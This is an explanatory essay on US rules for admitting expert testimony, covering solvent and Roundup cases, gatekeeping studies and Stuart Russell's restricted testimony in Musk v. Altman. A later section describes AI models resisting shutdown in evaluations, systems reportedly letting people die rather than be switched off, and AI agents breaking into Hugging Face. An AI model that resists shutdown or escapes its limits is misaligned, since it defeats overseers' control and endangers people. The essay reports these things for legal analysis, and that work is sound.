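Rule 403 lets a judge exclude any relevant evidence, including expert testimony that satisfies Rule 702, if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value. The word "substantially" favours admission, because a judge cannot exclude evidence under this rule if its dangers only slightly outweigh its value. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that judges may use Rule 403 more firmly against experts than against ordinary witnesses, because jurors find expert evidence both powerful and hard to evaluate.

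Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Under Rule 703, however, an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if specialists in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. Experts could hardly work otherwise, since a doctor, for example, relies on nurses' notes and laboratory reports every day. The side that called the expert may reveal the material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This test reverses the balance in Rule 403 and favours keeping the material out.

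This limit is meant to stop a party from using an expert to relay the statements of people it has not called. An expert may give a view she reached by analysing what others told her, but if she only repeats what they said, she adds no expertise. The Constitution makes the limit stricter in criminal cases. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic scientist gave opinions about seized drugs based on notes by a colleague who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that when an expert conveys an absent analyst's statements, and they support her opinion only if they are true, the jury is hearing them as evidence that they are true. If they are also the kind of statement made for use in a prosecution, the defendant is normally entitled to confront the person who made them.

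### One opinion through every test

In the solvent case, the worker's toxicologist concludes that the solvent caused the nerve damage. Her evidence is a rat experiment, a published study of factory workers and her client's medical file. Her method is differential etiology, which Christen describes as listing every plausible cause of a patient's illness and eliminating them until the most likely one remains.

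Under *Frye*, the judge would probably let her testify, because doctors and courts widely accept the method. The *Daubert* factors are more mixed. Other researchers can repeat the rat experiment and the worker study, and the worker study has passed peer review. But differential etiology has no known error rate in cases like this, because people rarely learn the true cause. The judge has to decide how much weight to give the missing error rate.

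*Joiner* directs her to the gap between the studies and the client. If the rats breathed a hundred times the factory dose, the toxicologist must explain why the result carries over. The worker study is closer, and here simple arithmetic helps. If exposed workers develop nerve damage at three times the ordinary rate, and the study is sound, two of every three cases among them are cases that would not otherwise have occurred:

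(3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The solvent then probably caused a case picked at random. At one and a half times the ordinary rate, the probability that it did is 0.33, so the toxicologist needs something more about this client, such as good evidence that other common causes are absent.

The medical file matters for the "sufficient facts or data" condition. Diabetes often damages nerves, so if the toxicologist wrote that her client was not diabetic without looking at a blood test, the judge may exclude the whole opinion, however good the rat and factory studies are. If the evidence shows only that the solvent "probably" caused the damage, an opinion that it "certainly" did overstates the evidence.

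Suppose also that a co-worker told her by telephone that the factory's ventilation had been broken all winter. If toxicologists reasonably use such accounts to estimate exposure, she may use this one. Her client's lawyers should call the co-worker to prove that the ventilation was broken. Under Rule 403, the judge might refuse to let the jury watch a video of the rats convulsing and still admit her opinion. The manufacturer's toxicologist faces the same tests and may pass them too, because the judge decides whether each opinion is reliable enough to hear, not which one is right.

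### Appeal courts since the amendment

The expert testimony in *Engilis* failed because of the plaintiff's medical records. Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His oncologist, Dr. Schneider, used a differential etiology to blame the weedkiller. He ruled out obesity as a cause because a fact sheet of unknown authorship listed Engilis as "negative" for it. Under cross-examination before the judge, Schneider was shown medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. He conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then offered two arguments, neither of them in his report, that obesity does not cause this cancer anyway. One relied on his 34 years of practice and the other on an article he had found on Google the night before.

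The trial judge excluded Schneider's testimony. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup caused his own illness, so Monsanto won without a trial. Christen upheld the ruling in August 2025, writing that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". The statement mattered because the same trial judge had once called the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits", according to Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*. The appeals court did not require Schneider to rule out every other cause, and it accepted that clinical experience may carry more weight when a disease is rare and little has been published about it. His testimony failed because he claimed to have ruled out obesity but could not explain how.

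In *EcoFactor*, a jury had found that Google's Nest thermostats infringed a patent and awarded about $20 million. EcoFactor's damages expert testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain rate per thermostat. Their licences recorded lump sums, with a preamble in which EcoFactor stated that it believed the rate was reasonable. Two of the licences added that the sum was not based on sales and was not a royalty. The expert also relied on the word of EcoFactor's chief executive, who had never seen the companies' sales figures. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages by 8 votes to 2. Moore also criticised the trial judge for giving no reasons for allowing the testimony. The judge had told Google's lawyers that they could cross-examine the expert.

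Both courts applied the rule as it stood before December 2023, because the trial judges had ruled under that version, but they described the amendment as confirming what the law already was.

In July 2026, by contrast, the Second Circuit restored three excluded experts in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. Families claimed that acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken in pregnancy had caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. The trial judge had excluded all five of their original experts on whether the drug can cause these conditions. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of the other two and said it was not deciding whether the drug does any harm.

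Most of the argument concerned Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He had used the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a statistical association is causal. The trial judge objected that he had assessed autism and ADHD in a single analysis although doctors diagnose them differently. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* recounts that the appeals court replied that epidemiologists routinely do this and that he had given his reasons. The jury could decide whether the combined analysis was convincing. The court also held that an expert may prefer one study to another for a coherent scientific reason without cherry-picking. It still excluded two experts, because one had not weighed the Bradford Hill criteria properly and the other never explained how he got from the studies to his threshold for a harmful dose.

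*Engilis* and *Rutledge* are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because Schneider gave almost no reasons for his key step, while Baccarelli gave reasons that the trial judge found weak. Some defence lawyers still see *Rutledge* as a retreat. In *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, Alexander (2026) argues that the court considered whether the experts' methods were generally accepted instead of how reliably the experts had applied them. The manufacturer, Kenvue, had petitioned the full court for a rehearing by the end of August, according to Hollingsworth LLP (2026), a law firm supporting the company.

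### Exclude weak testimony or leave it to cross-examination?

The judges in *EcoFactor* all agreed that an expert needs an adequate factual basis, but they divided over what to do when the facts are in dispute. Moore, for the majority, read the licences as ruling out the expert's view. Judge Stark dissented, arguing that a reasonable jury could have believed the chief executive and that the drafting committee had expressly left such conflicts to juries. He feared that trial judges would start settling factual disputes in the name of reliability. Judge Reyna's dissent added that the jury had heard the same rate from the chief executive without objection, and had apparently awarded damages at a much lower rate.

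In 2026 a panel of the same court voted two to one to restore two experts in *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, with Stark writing for the majority, as Jenner & Block's *A Recent Federal Circuit Decision Has Clouded the District Court’s Gatekeeping Role* reports. Judge Prost dissented, arguing that a survey method that fails under questioning is unreliable no matter when the flaw comes to light, and that the judge must then intervene, according to JD Supra's *Gatekeeping in Flux (Again?)*. In June the full court declined to rehear the case.

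The regional appeals courts differ too. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*, the Fourth Circuit faulted a trial judge for digging too far into the facts behind an expert's opinion, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Union Carbide's petition to the Supreme Court, reproduced on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* page, claimed that two circuits always leave challenges to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five require the judge to find the basis sufficient first. The petition may exaggerate the split, since the company had lost in the Fourth Circuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 May 2026, leaving the question unsettled. During argument in another drug case, an Eleventh Circuit judge called the line between gatekeeper and decision-maker "unintelligible".

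People who favour exclusion share Learned Hand's doubts about jurors. They worry that jurors may believe a bad expert even after a vigorous cross-examination, and that a single baseless opinion can support a verdict of millions. People who favour admission answer that judges are lay people too. They add that a plaintiff who wrongly loses her only expert usually loses the case at once, whereas a wrongly admitted expert still faces cross-examination, an opposing expert and the jury's doubts. The strength of this argument depends on how well jurors recognise weak testimony once the other side has attacked it, and on whether judges recognise it any better.

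### How well judges do it

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges across the United States for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). About nine in ten approved of the gatekeeping role, but nearly half thought their education had left them badly prepared for the scientific evidence they faced. When asked to explain the Daubert factors, most judges showed a clear understanding of peer review and general acceptance. Only about one in twenty did so for testability and error rate, although large majorities had called both useful.

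The survey may make judges look worse than they are, because they had to explain terms to an interviewer rather than use them in a case where lawyers on both sides point out the problems. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) came closer to the real task in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*. They sent Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist to describe an experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, while others read about one that lacked a proper control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or used an assistant who knew what result to expect. Half the judges were told that a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

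Neither the flaws nor the publication reliably affected whether the 144 judges who replied would admit the testimony. Only 17 per cent would have admitted it. Because so few would admit any version, and about 18 judges read each of the eight versions, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell good research from bad. Still, it found no sign that judges draw the distinction *Daubert* requires, and Chorn and Kovera (2019) later found judges similarly unresponsive to differences in scientific quality. The 144 judges had no opposing brief to read, however, and in a real case the manufacturer's lawyer would have pointed out the missing control group.

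### Asking what the experts believe

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Consensus Rule* (2022) that better training for judges would not solve the problem, because *Daubert* requires lay people to answer a question beyond their competence. In his view, a court should ask whether the relevant expert community believes that the solvent damages nerves, rather than whether it does. The fact-finder would defer to the community's conclusion, whereas under *Frye* a judge checks that a field accepts a method and the jury then draws its own scientific conclusions. Experts would testify mainly about the state of opinion in their field.

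Cheng's proposal directly addresses the weakness created by letting parties select their own experts. Under Rule 702, judges test each expert separately, so a jury may never learn that a profession splits 95 to 5. Under Cheng's rule, the manufacturer would prove that split. The parties would still choose the witnesses who describe the field, but the other side could check those descriptions against surveys, review articles and official reports.

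Critics can object that the rule's result depends on who counts as part of the community. Bite-mark matching has long had believers among the forensic dentists who practise it, but the 2016 review by the president's advisers found that it fell far short of scientific validity. A court that polled the dentists would get a different answer from one that polled statisticians and research scientists. Deciding whom to include takes some of the scientific judgement that the rule was meant to spare lay people. A broad community is harder for one profession to dominate, but it includes many people who have never studied the question.

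The dispute over acetaminophen shows why a divided field is a problem for Cheng's rule. In 2021, a "Consensus Statement" by thirteen authors and 78 signatories urged caution about using the drug in pregnancy but did not conclude that it causes autism or ADHD. Other scientists and the American obstetricians' professional body objected, and the federal drug regulator had repeatedly found the evidence too limited to determine causation. The Second Circuit noted in a footnote that the "consensus" was only that of the people who signed. Under *Rutledge*, a jury may hear such a dispute. If Cheng's rule required the families to prove that the field believes in a causal link, they would probably lose, and so might the first victims of any new hazard, whose injuries come before the research. Accepting a substantial minority view as enough would protect them better, but it would bring back the contest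 between experts that Cheng wants to avoid.

When courts defer to a field, they also adopt its mistakes, and they give interested parties a reason to organise statements and surveys of their own. Some questions are also ones on which no community has a view. Toxicologists may agree that a solvent can damage nerves, but only the hired experts have examined this worker. Somebody must therefore apply the general finding to her medical file, and a judge or jury must decide whether they did it well.

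## AI catastrophe testimony in Musk v. Altman

In March 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, applied these rules to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert on the dangers of AI. She let him tell a jury that AI carries substantial risks but barred him from saying they could become catastrophic.

### The lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk wanted to damage a competitor of xAI, his AI company, launched in 2023, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Local News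 Matters, a Bay Area news site, put the value of his claim at up to $134 billion.

The dangers of AI came up at the trial because of what Musk said his gift to OpenAI was for, though the jury did not have to decide whether AI is dangerous. Musk and Altman both say they wanted OpenAI to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything they do. If the race to build AGI is dangerous, Musk's lawyers could argue that OpenAI abandoned the purpose of his gift when it joined that race for profit.

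### Three opinions admitted and one excluded

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the best-known AI textbook. His report for Musk offered four opinions, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude them all. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman's signature made the motion awkward for OpenAI, but it did little to help Russell under Rule 702, because people can sign such a statement without a method for estimating the risk.

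The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) on 25 March. In it, Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on its safety.

His first opinion was that AI is a powerful and transformative technology. His second was that it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction unless people invest more in understanding and controlling it. OpenAI objected that he had no opinion on its own safety practices, so his general views could not help the jury. The judge disagreed, writing that testimony about the technology's power and risks was directly related to Musk's theory and could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company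 himself. Presumably she reasoned that jurors who came to distrust commercial AI developers would have to distrust Musk as well.

Russell's third opinion was that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks. OpenAI said this rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers admitted it because Russell had long experience, including policy work and co-founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and had cited the huge private investments in the technology. She relied on an earlier appeals ruling that forty years in an industry gave an expert a sufficient basis to testify.

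Russell's testimony may have warranted more generous treatment than Dr. Schneider's, which the *Engilis* court excluded despite his long experience. Schneider could not explain a key step in his reasoning about one patient, whereas Russell made a broad claim about incentives, and anyone could check the investment figures behind it.

The fourth opinion read: "Were the risks of AI not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic." OpenAI called it speculative and unreliable. It objected in particular that Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction without analysing them himself. Musk's side had confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt these probabilities as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot act as a "conduit" for hearsay. Applying the test in Rule 403, she added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the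 opinion's value as evidence "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

The conduit language comes from *United States v. Shih*, a criminal case, but Rule 703 would probably have led to the same result in this civil suit. Gonzalez Rogers treated newspaper articles similarly. Musk wanted to use testimony in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, answered questions about a *Wall Street Journal* article she had not written, and the judge excluded the passages quoting the article. She allowed questions to Helen Toner, another former director, about an *Economist* article that Toner and McCauley had written. By the same logic, a scientist who had published an extinction estimate could at least have answered questions about it, although the estimate would still have had to satisfy Rules 702 and 403.

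The judge excluded Russell's entire fourth opinion, though both of her reasons concerned the probabilities and his one-sentence summary contained none. She did not explain why he could not say, without giving figures, that the risks might become catastrophic, and the lawyers were soon arguing about that.

### Whose probabilities were they?

At the hearing on 13 March, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. The lawyer said that Russell had no scientific basis for this and that jurors who heard it might start worrying about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk.

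The annual figures make the risk sound smaller than it is, because it adds up over time. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it is about 26 per cent.

Russell had answered questions on the subject under oath on 2 December 2025, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes from the transcript. Asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk from AGI, he replied "that's the right question" but did not offer one. He said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had spoken of a 25 per cent risk, and Russell could say only that this was Acemoglu's best guess from everything he knew. He put the estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI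 companies in the same range. When the lawyer asked again about a reliable percentage, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

Russell himself argued that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing these experts and executives said suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low. To compare their estimates with an annual limit, he would have had to convert them to annual rates. A 25 per cent risk spread over ten years is about 2.8 per cent a year, close to the top of the 1 to 3 per cent range that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him. That range may therefore have been Russell's conversion of other people's guesses, which would explain how OpenAI could call the figure his while Musk's side said he did not adopt it. This is conjecture, but it fits his answers better than the idea that he had worked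 out a probability and later dropped it.

The judge had good reason to keep the figures from the jury. Musk's expert could not explain how the forecasters had reached them, and OpenAI could not have learned more by cross-examining him.

### What the jury heard

On 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared it for Russell's testimony. Molo argued that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had barred only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction, so Russell could still refer to the risk, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The wording of her order partly supported him, but she said that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

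Molo said it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury when OpenAI presented itself as a company concerned with safety. "This is a real risk, we all could die," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge answered that it was also ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field. She accepted that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial about them, but "that is not this trial".

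In March she had objected that the probabilities were unsupported and second-hand. Now she was mainly worried that the jury would be distracted from a dispute about a charity, which is also a ground for exclusion under Rule 403. Distraction is the better reason for banning the subject altogether, because a warning can distract jurors just as much without numbers. But it is harder to reconcile with her finding that AI's potential risks were directly related to Musk's case. She seems to have allowed as much discussion of danger as the jury needed to follow Musk's theory, and excluded the part most likely to dominate the trial.

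Russell, the only expert Musk called to address AI technology directly, testified on 4 May. Musk's lawyers had about thirty minutes to question him. He described algorithmic discrimination, misinformation, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and cyberattacks. When he predicted growing job losses, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and the judge told Musk's lawyers to move on. They promptly asked about jobs again, and the judge sustained another objection, according to TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), which reposted a live blog of the trial. The judge also struck out a remark about Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, as outside the scope of his testimony.

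He came closest to the forbidden subject when he spoke about competition. He said that whichever company built AGI first would gain a very big and growing advantage, and ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he called the "winner take all" struggle itself a threat to humanity. He concluded that there was a tension between pursuing AGI and safety.

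The jury also learned that Stuart Russell was charging $5,000 an hour. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion*, that rate covered 40 hours of preparation and was ten times the low end of the usual range for experts in prominent cases. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* adds that he charged $1,500 an hour after that and expected about $235,000 in total, which would be roughly 63 hours of work.

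eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyers used cross-examination to narrow the relevance of Russell's testimony. He had come to explain pressures on the whole industry. He had not assessed OpenAI's internal safety policies or reviewed its corporate documents in detail, so he could not say whether those pressures had led OpenAI to neglect safety. OpenAI had cited the same limitation in March as a reason to exclude him, but the judge left it for the jury to weigh. Cross-examination brought out the limitation without requiring jurors to understand computer science.

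The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, who told them on 28 April, his first day of testimony, that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). The court did not need to test his fears for reliability, because he was testifying as a party to the case and they helped to explain why he had founded OpenAI. The jury therefore heard the most extreme claim about AI from a man with billions of dollars at stake in the industry, while the expert who could have explained or qualified it had to avoid the subject. Lawyers have good reason to distinguish a witness's motives from proof that he is right, but jurors may find that distinction harder to keep in mind.

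### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him came before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 for his first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was advisory, meaning the judge could accept or reject it, and she adopted it the same day.

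To reach this verdict, the jurors had to decide when Musk knew, or should have known, that OpenAI was becoming a commercial business. Russell's testimony had nothing to do with that question, so the verdict would have been the same whether or not they found him convincing or thought he was overpaid. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the jurors also did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments.

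Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal International Business Times Australia reported in the summer is in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. An appeal in this case would probably focus on the time limits for filing suit. If Musk's lawyers also challenged the restrictions on Russell's testimony, they would have to show that the judge had abused her wide discretion and that the error could have affected a verdict about dates. Her order seems likely to stand. It does not bind other judges, so its influence will depend on whether they find its reasoning persuasive.

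### Five kinds of evidence in a trial about AI risk

Suppose the trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined takes place. A state sues a developer to stop it from releasing a model, claiming the model could cause a catastrophe. The danger would be the main issue, so nobody could call testimony about it a distraction, but the state's experts would still have to satisfy Rule 702. The predictions below are based on the rule's wording and how Gonzalez Rogers applied it, and other judges might well differ.

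A laboratory evaluation fits the Daubert factors best. In one common design, researchers put a model in a simulated workplace, tell it that someone is about to switch it off, and record what it does. Other researchers can repeat the test, and the original team can publish its instructions and scoring rules and state how uncertain the result is. If the model resists in 30 of 100 independent runs, its true rate of resistance in that test probably lies between about 20 and 40 per cent. A judge would probably admit this evidence through a witness who had run the test or analysed its records.

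Russell said at his deposition that there was evidence of systems letting people die rather than be switched off, and PC Gamer suggests he may have meant an experiment by Anthropic. An expert who testified that a model had done this in a simulation would be reporting a result. It would be harder to defend the conclusion that the same model would kill people in ordinary use, because the expert would have to explain why behaviour in an artificial scenario carries over, or face the objection that defeated the experts in *Joiner*. The developer could also object if the state had tested an older model than the one it wanted to stop. Russell's remark about Mythos was struck, which shows how easily evidence about a new model can fall outside what a witness is there to discuss.

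An investigated incident leaves less doubt about whether the behaviour can happen outside a laboratory, because it already has. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator who examined the records of such an incident could probably testify about what the agents did and how they got in, much as an engineer reconstructs a crash. The judge would look harder at opinions about why the agents did it, since two investigators may read the same messages differently. She would also want to know whether the developer chose which records the investigators saw.

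An incident report would be harder to get admitted as evidence than testimony from the person who wrote it. In Musk v. Altman, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation, because she did not want a trial within the trial about the quality of the inquiry. She also excluded press releases and letters about decisions by two state attorneys general, partly because nobody from their offices would be available for cross-examination. A state that wanted to use an incident report would therefore be wise to call the people who wrote it. Even then, one intrusion would show that AI agents can escape their limits and do damage, but would not by itself show that they could cause mass death.

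A causal argument explains how a catastrophe could come about. In one version, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A more capable system would be better at avoiding shutdown, and people might be unable to stop it. Rule 702 does not require an experiment for every opinion, and Gonzalez Rogers's order cites *Engilis* for the principle that a judge may test the reliability of an expert's reasoning. She admitted Russell's third opinion, which was itself a causal argument about incentives, supported by his experience and the investment figures.

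A court would probably admit the early steps of an argument about loss of control, where evaluations and incidents provide some evidence, and be more reluctant to admit the later steps towards extinction. A careful expert would explain how disaster could happen without estimating how likely it is. The developer's lawyers could then attack each step, and jurors could follow much of the dispute, because outsiders can spot a missing step in an argument more easily than a flaw in a calculation.

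Courts often accept surveys, for instance as evidence of whether shoppers confuse two brands. A well-run survey of AI researchers would avoid some of the faults in Russell's list of famous people's estimates. Its author could testify about whom she asked, how many replied and how she worded the questions, so OpenAI's complaint about unsourced hearsay would be much weaker. A judge would probably admit the survey to show what researchers believed, which would matter if the developer claimed that no serious scientist had warned of the danger. The survey is weaker as proof of the danger itself. If none of the researchers can reliably estimate the risk of extinction, averaging their answers does not produce a reliable estimate. Many may also have taken their view from the same few people, in which case their number adds little to the evidence, as Goldman's formula shows.

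An expert may also give a personal probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Judges do not generally object to rough numbers. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that between 50 and 75 per cent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that no science supported his method. At the hearing, the judge had pressed Musk's lawyers on this and seemed reassured to hear that Wazzan had also funded young companies as a venture capitalist. She ruled that he had explained his estimate adequately, whether or not she agreed with it. His inputs included Musk's share of the money that OpenAI had received before Musk left in 2018.

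Wazzan's range was wide and had no known error rate, so an extinction estimate would not fail for those reasons alone. But Wazzan adopted his number and built it partly from payments that OpenAI could check. An expert who did the same for extinction might break the forecast into steps. Suppose she gives a 40 per cent chance that developers will build AGI by 2050, a 25 per cent chance that they will then lose control of it, and a 10 per cent chance that this will kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 1 per cent. The calculation is easy to follow, but each input is a judgement. Another expert who halves all three gets about 0.1 per cent, and a third who doubles them gets 8 per cent. The judge could not tell from the method which expert is right, and would probably exclude all three figures as unsupported by sufficient facts.

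Experience would not help much either. Russell has watched companies respond to incentives for decades, so he has a basis for predicting that they will keep doing so. But no expert has seen people lose control of AGI even once, let alone enough times to learn how often that ends in extinction. A forecaster with a good record on nearer events could offer something like an error rate, but the developer would reply that predicting next year's models well is no evidence of skill in predicting extinction.

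### Weak claims or an unsuitable forum?

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe may see the exclusion of Russell's fourth opinion as confirmation. They have a point about the probabilities. When an expert on the subject testifies that he does not know how other experts reached their figures, legislators and voters have as much reason as a judge to distrust those figures.

The other grounds for exclusion matter less outside a trial. Gonzalez Rogers objected to Russell relaying other people's estimates because OpenAI could not question those people, but a legislative committee can invite them to answer questions. She also feared that the jury would be sidetracked, but a legislature considering AI regulation should consider the largest possible harm. OpenAI's lawyer warned that jurors might worry about their families, which in a dispute over a charity could push them towards a verdict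 for reasons unrelated to the law. A voter deciding whether to support a safety law may reasonably consider the danger to her family, provided the evidence for it is sound. Under Rule 403, the size of a threatened harm can count against the testimony because a more frightening claim is more likely to prejudice a jury, whereas a regulator has more reason to investigate a claim if the harm would be greater.

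Judges also have to rule on the evidence the parties submit by a fixed date, however thin it is. Regulators can ask for more tests and decide later, or act provisionally while they wait. They often have to act on forecasts that would do badly under Rule 702, because the error rate for forecasts of an unprecedented event usually can't be estimated reliably until similar events have happened several times. A court's refusal to hear a forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether a government should prepare for the event.

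The exclusion also kept out an argument that did not depend on an accurate probability estimate. Russell's main point at his deposition was that nobody had shown the risk to be acceptably small. The lowest figure in the disputed range, 1 per cent a year, is a million times the level he thought people would accept. Even if that figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times above that level. A guess with no method behind it could be wrong by a factor of a million or more, but then the risk is unknown, and Russell's complaint was that companies were building more capable systems without knowing it. The complaint has most force where a developer has to show that its product is safe, whereas in Musk v. Altman it was Musk who had to prove his case, a breach of a charitable trust.

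## How cross-examination and disclosure test an expert

An expert whom the judge admits still has to face cross-examination by the other side's lawyer. How well he can question her depends mostly on what he has learned before the trial, so disclosure rules matter as much as his courtroom skill.

### What each side must hand over

The worker's toxicologist must disclose her opinions, publications, recent cases and pay, along with her exhibits and the "facts or data" she considered. "Considered" covers more than "relied on", so if she read a study that found no nerve damage and set it aside, she must still list it. Under the Supreme Court of the United States' *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), each side must serve its reports at least 90 days before trial, unless the judge sets other dates, and then has 30 days to rebut the other side's report. At the deposition, a lawyer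 can also ask about testimony too old to be on her list of past cases.

The same amendments protect an expert's draft reports from disclosure. They also protect her communications with the lawyers who hired her, except those about her pay, any facts or data they gave her that she considered, and any assumptions they gave her that she relied on. If the worker's lawyer emails "assume the fans were off all day", the manufacturer can get that instruction. If he emails "page nine sounds too cautious", it normally can't. Under the committee's note to *Rule 26*, the other side can still get her testing notes and anything she said about her opinions to people other than the lawyers.

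Parties can also hire experts to help them prepare but not to testify. Disclosure does little about the selection effect, because the other side can learn what these experts think only in exceptional circumstances. If the worker's lawyers consulted three toxicologists before finding one they liked, the first three will usually stay hidden.

The drafting committee protected drafts from disclosure because disclosing them had raised costs and made lawyers and experts wary of writing to each other. Some parties hired two sets of experts, one to talk to freely and one to testify. In *Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a letter to the committee, the law professor and former trial lawyer Easton (2009) objected that jurors would no longer learn how far a lawyer had shaped an expert's opinion. He cited a case in which a lawyer wrote an expert's entire report and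 asked the expert to have it retyped on his own letterhead. He also pointed to the best-known rule of cross-examination, which is never to ask a question without knowing the answer. A lawyer who cannot find out before trial whether the other side wrote the report will not risk asking in front of the jury.

Easton was predicting the effects of a rule that had not yet come into force, and he conceded that many lawyers give their experts all the relevant information and let them reach their own conclusions. But his point about incentives still holds, because under the present rule a lawyer who does this gets little credit. The jury cannot compare him with an opponent who dictated his expert's conclusions.

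### Questions that test the reasoning

The manufacturer's lawyer might start with the limits of the toxicologist's expertise by asking whether she has ever diagnosed a patient. If she hasn't, she may know well what the solvent can do to nerves and still be a poor guide to what it did to this worker.

He might then turn to facts she did not examine, such as the factory's air measurements. Aldort and Burch (2011) note in *Amended Rule 26 No More Expert Games* that he can also ask why she chose one testing method over another, and whether she tried and rejected the other. OpenAI's lawyers challenged Stuart Russell in a similar way by bringing out which company documents he had not reviewed.

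The assumptions a lawyer gives an expert are often the easiest to attack. Suppose the toxicologist assumed eight hours of exposure a day because the worker's lawyer told her to, but the time sheets show two. Jurors can see that contradiction without knowing any toxicology. At the same concentration, the daily dose falls to a quarter of her figure, and she has to say whether that is enough to cause the damage.

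Her own earlier writing can cause similar trouble. If she wrote in 2019 that rats are a poor guide to how this solvent affects people, the lawyer will ask why she relies on rats now. She may have a good answer, such as newer research, but she has to give it on the spot.

The lawyer can also confront her with a textbook. Rule 803(18) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets him read a passage to the jury as evidence that its contents are true, once the witness, another expert or the judge has recognised the book as a reliable authority. If, according to the passage, this kind of nerve damage appears within weeks of exposure, but the worker fell ill two years after leaving the factory, the toxicologist must explain the difference. Her refusal to call the book authoritative won't keep the passage out if the manufacturer's own expert vouches for it.

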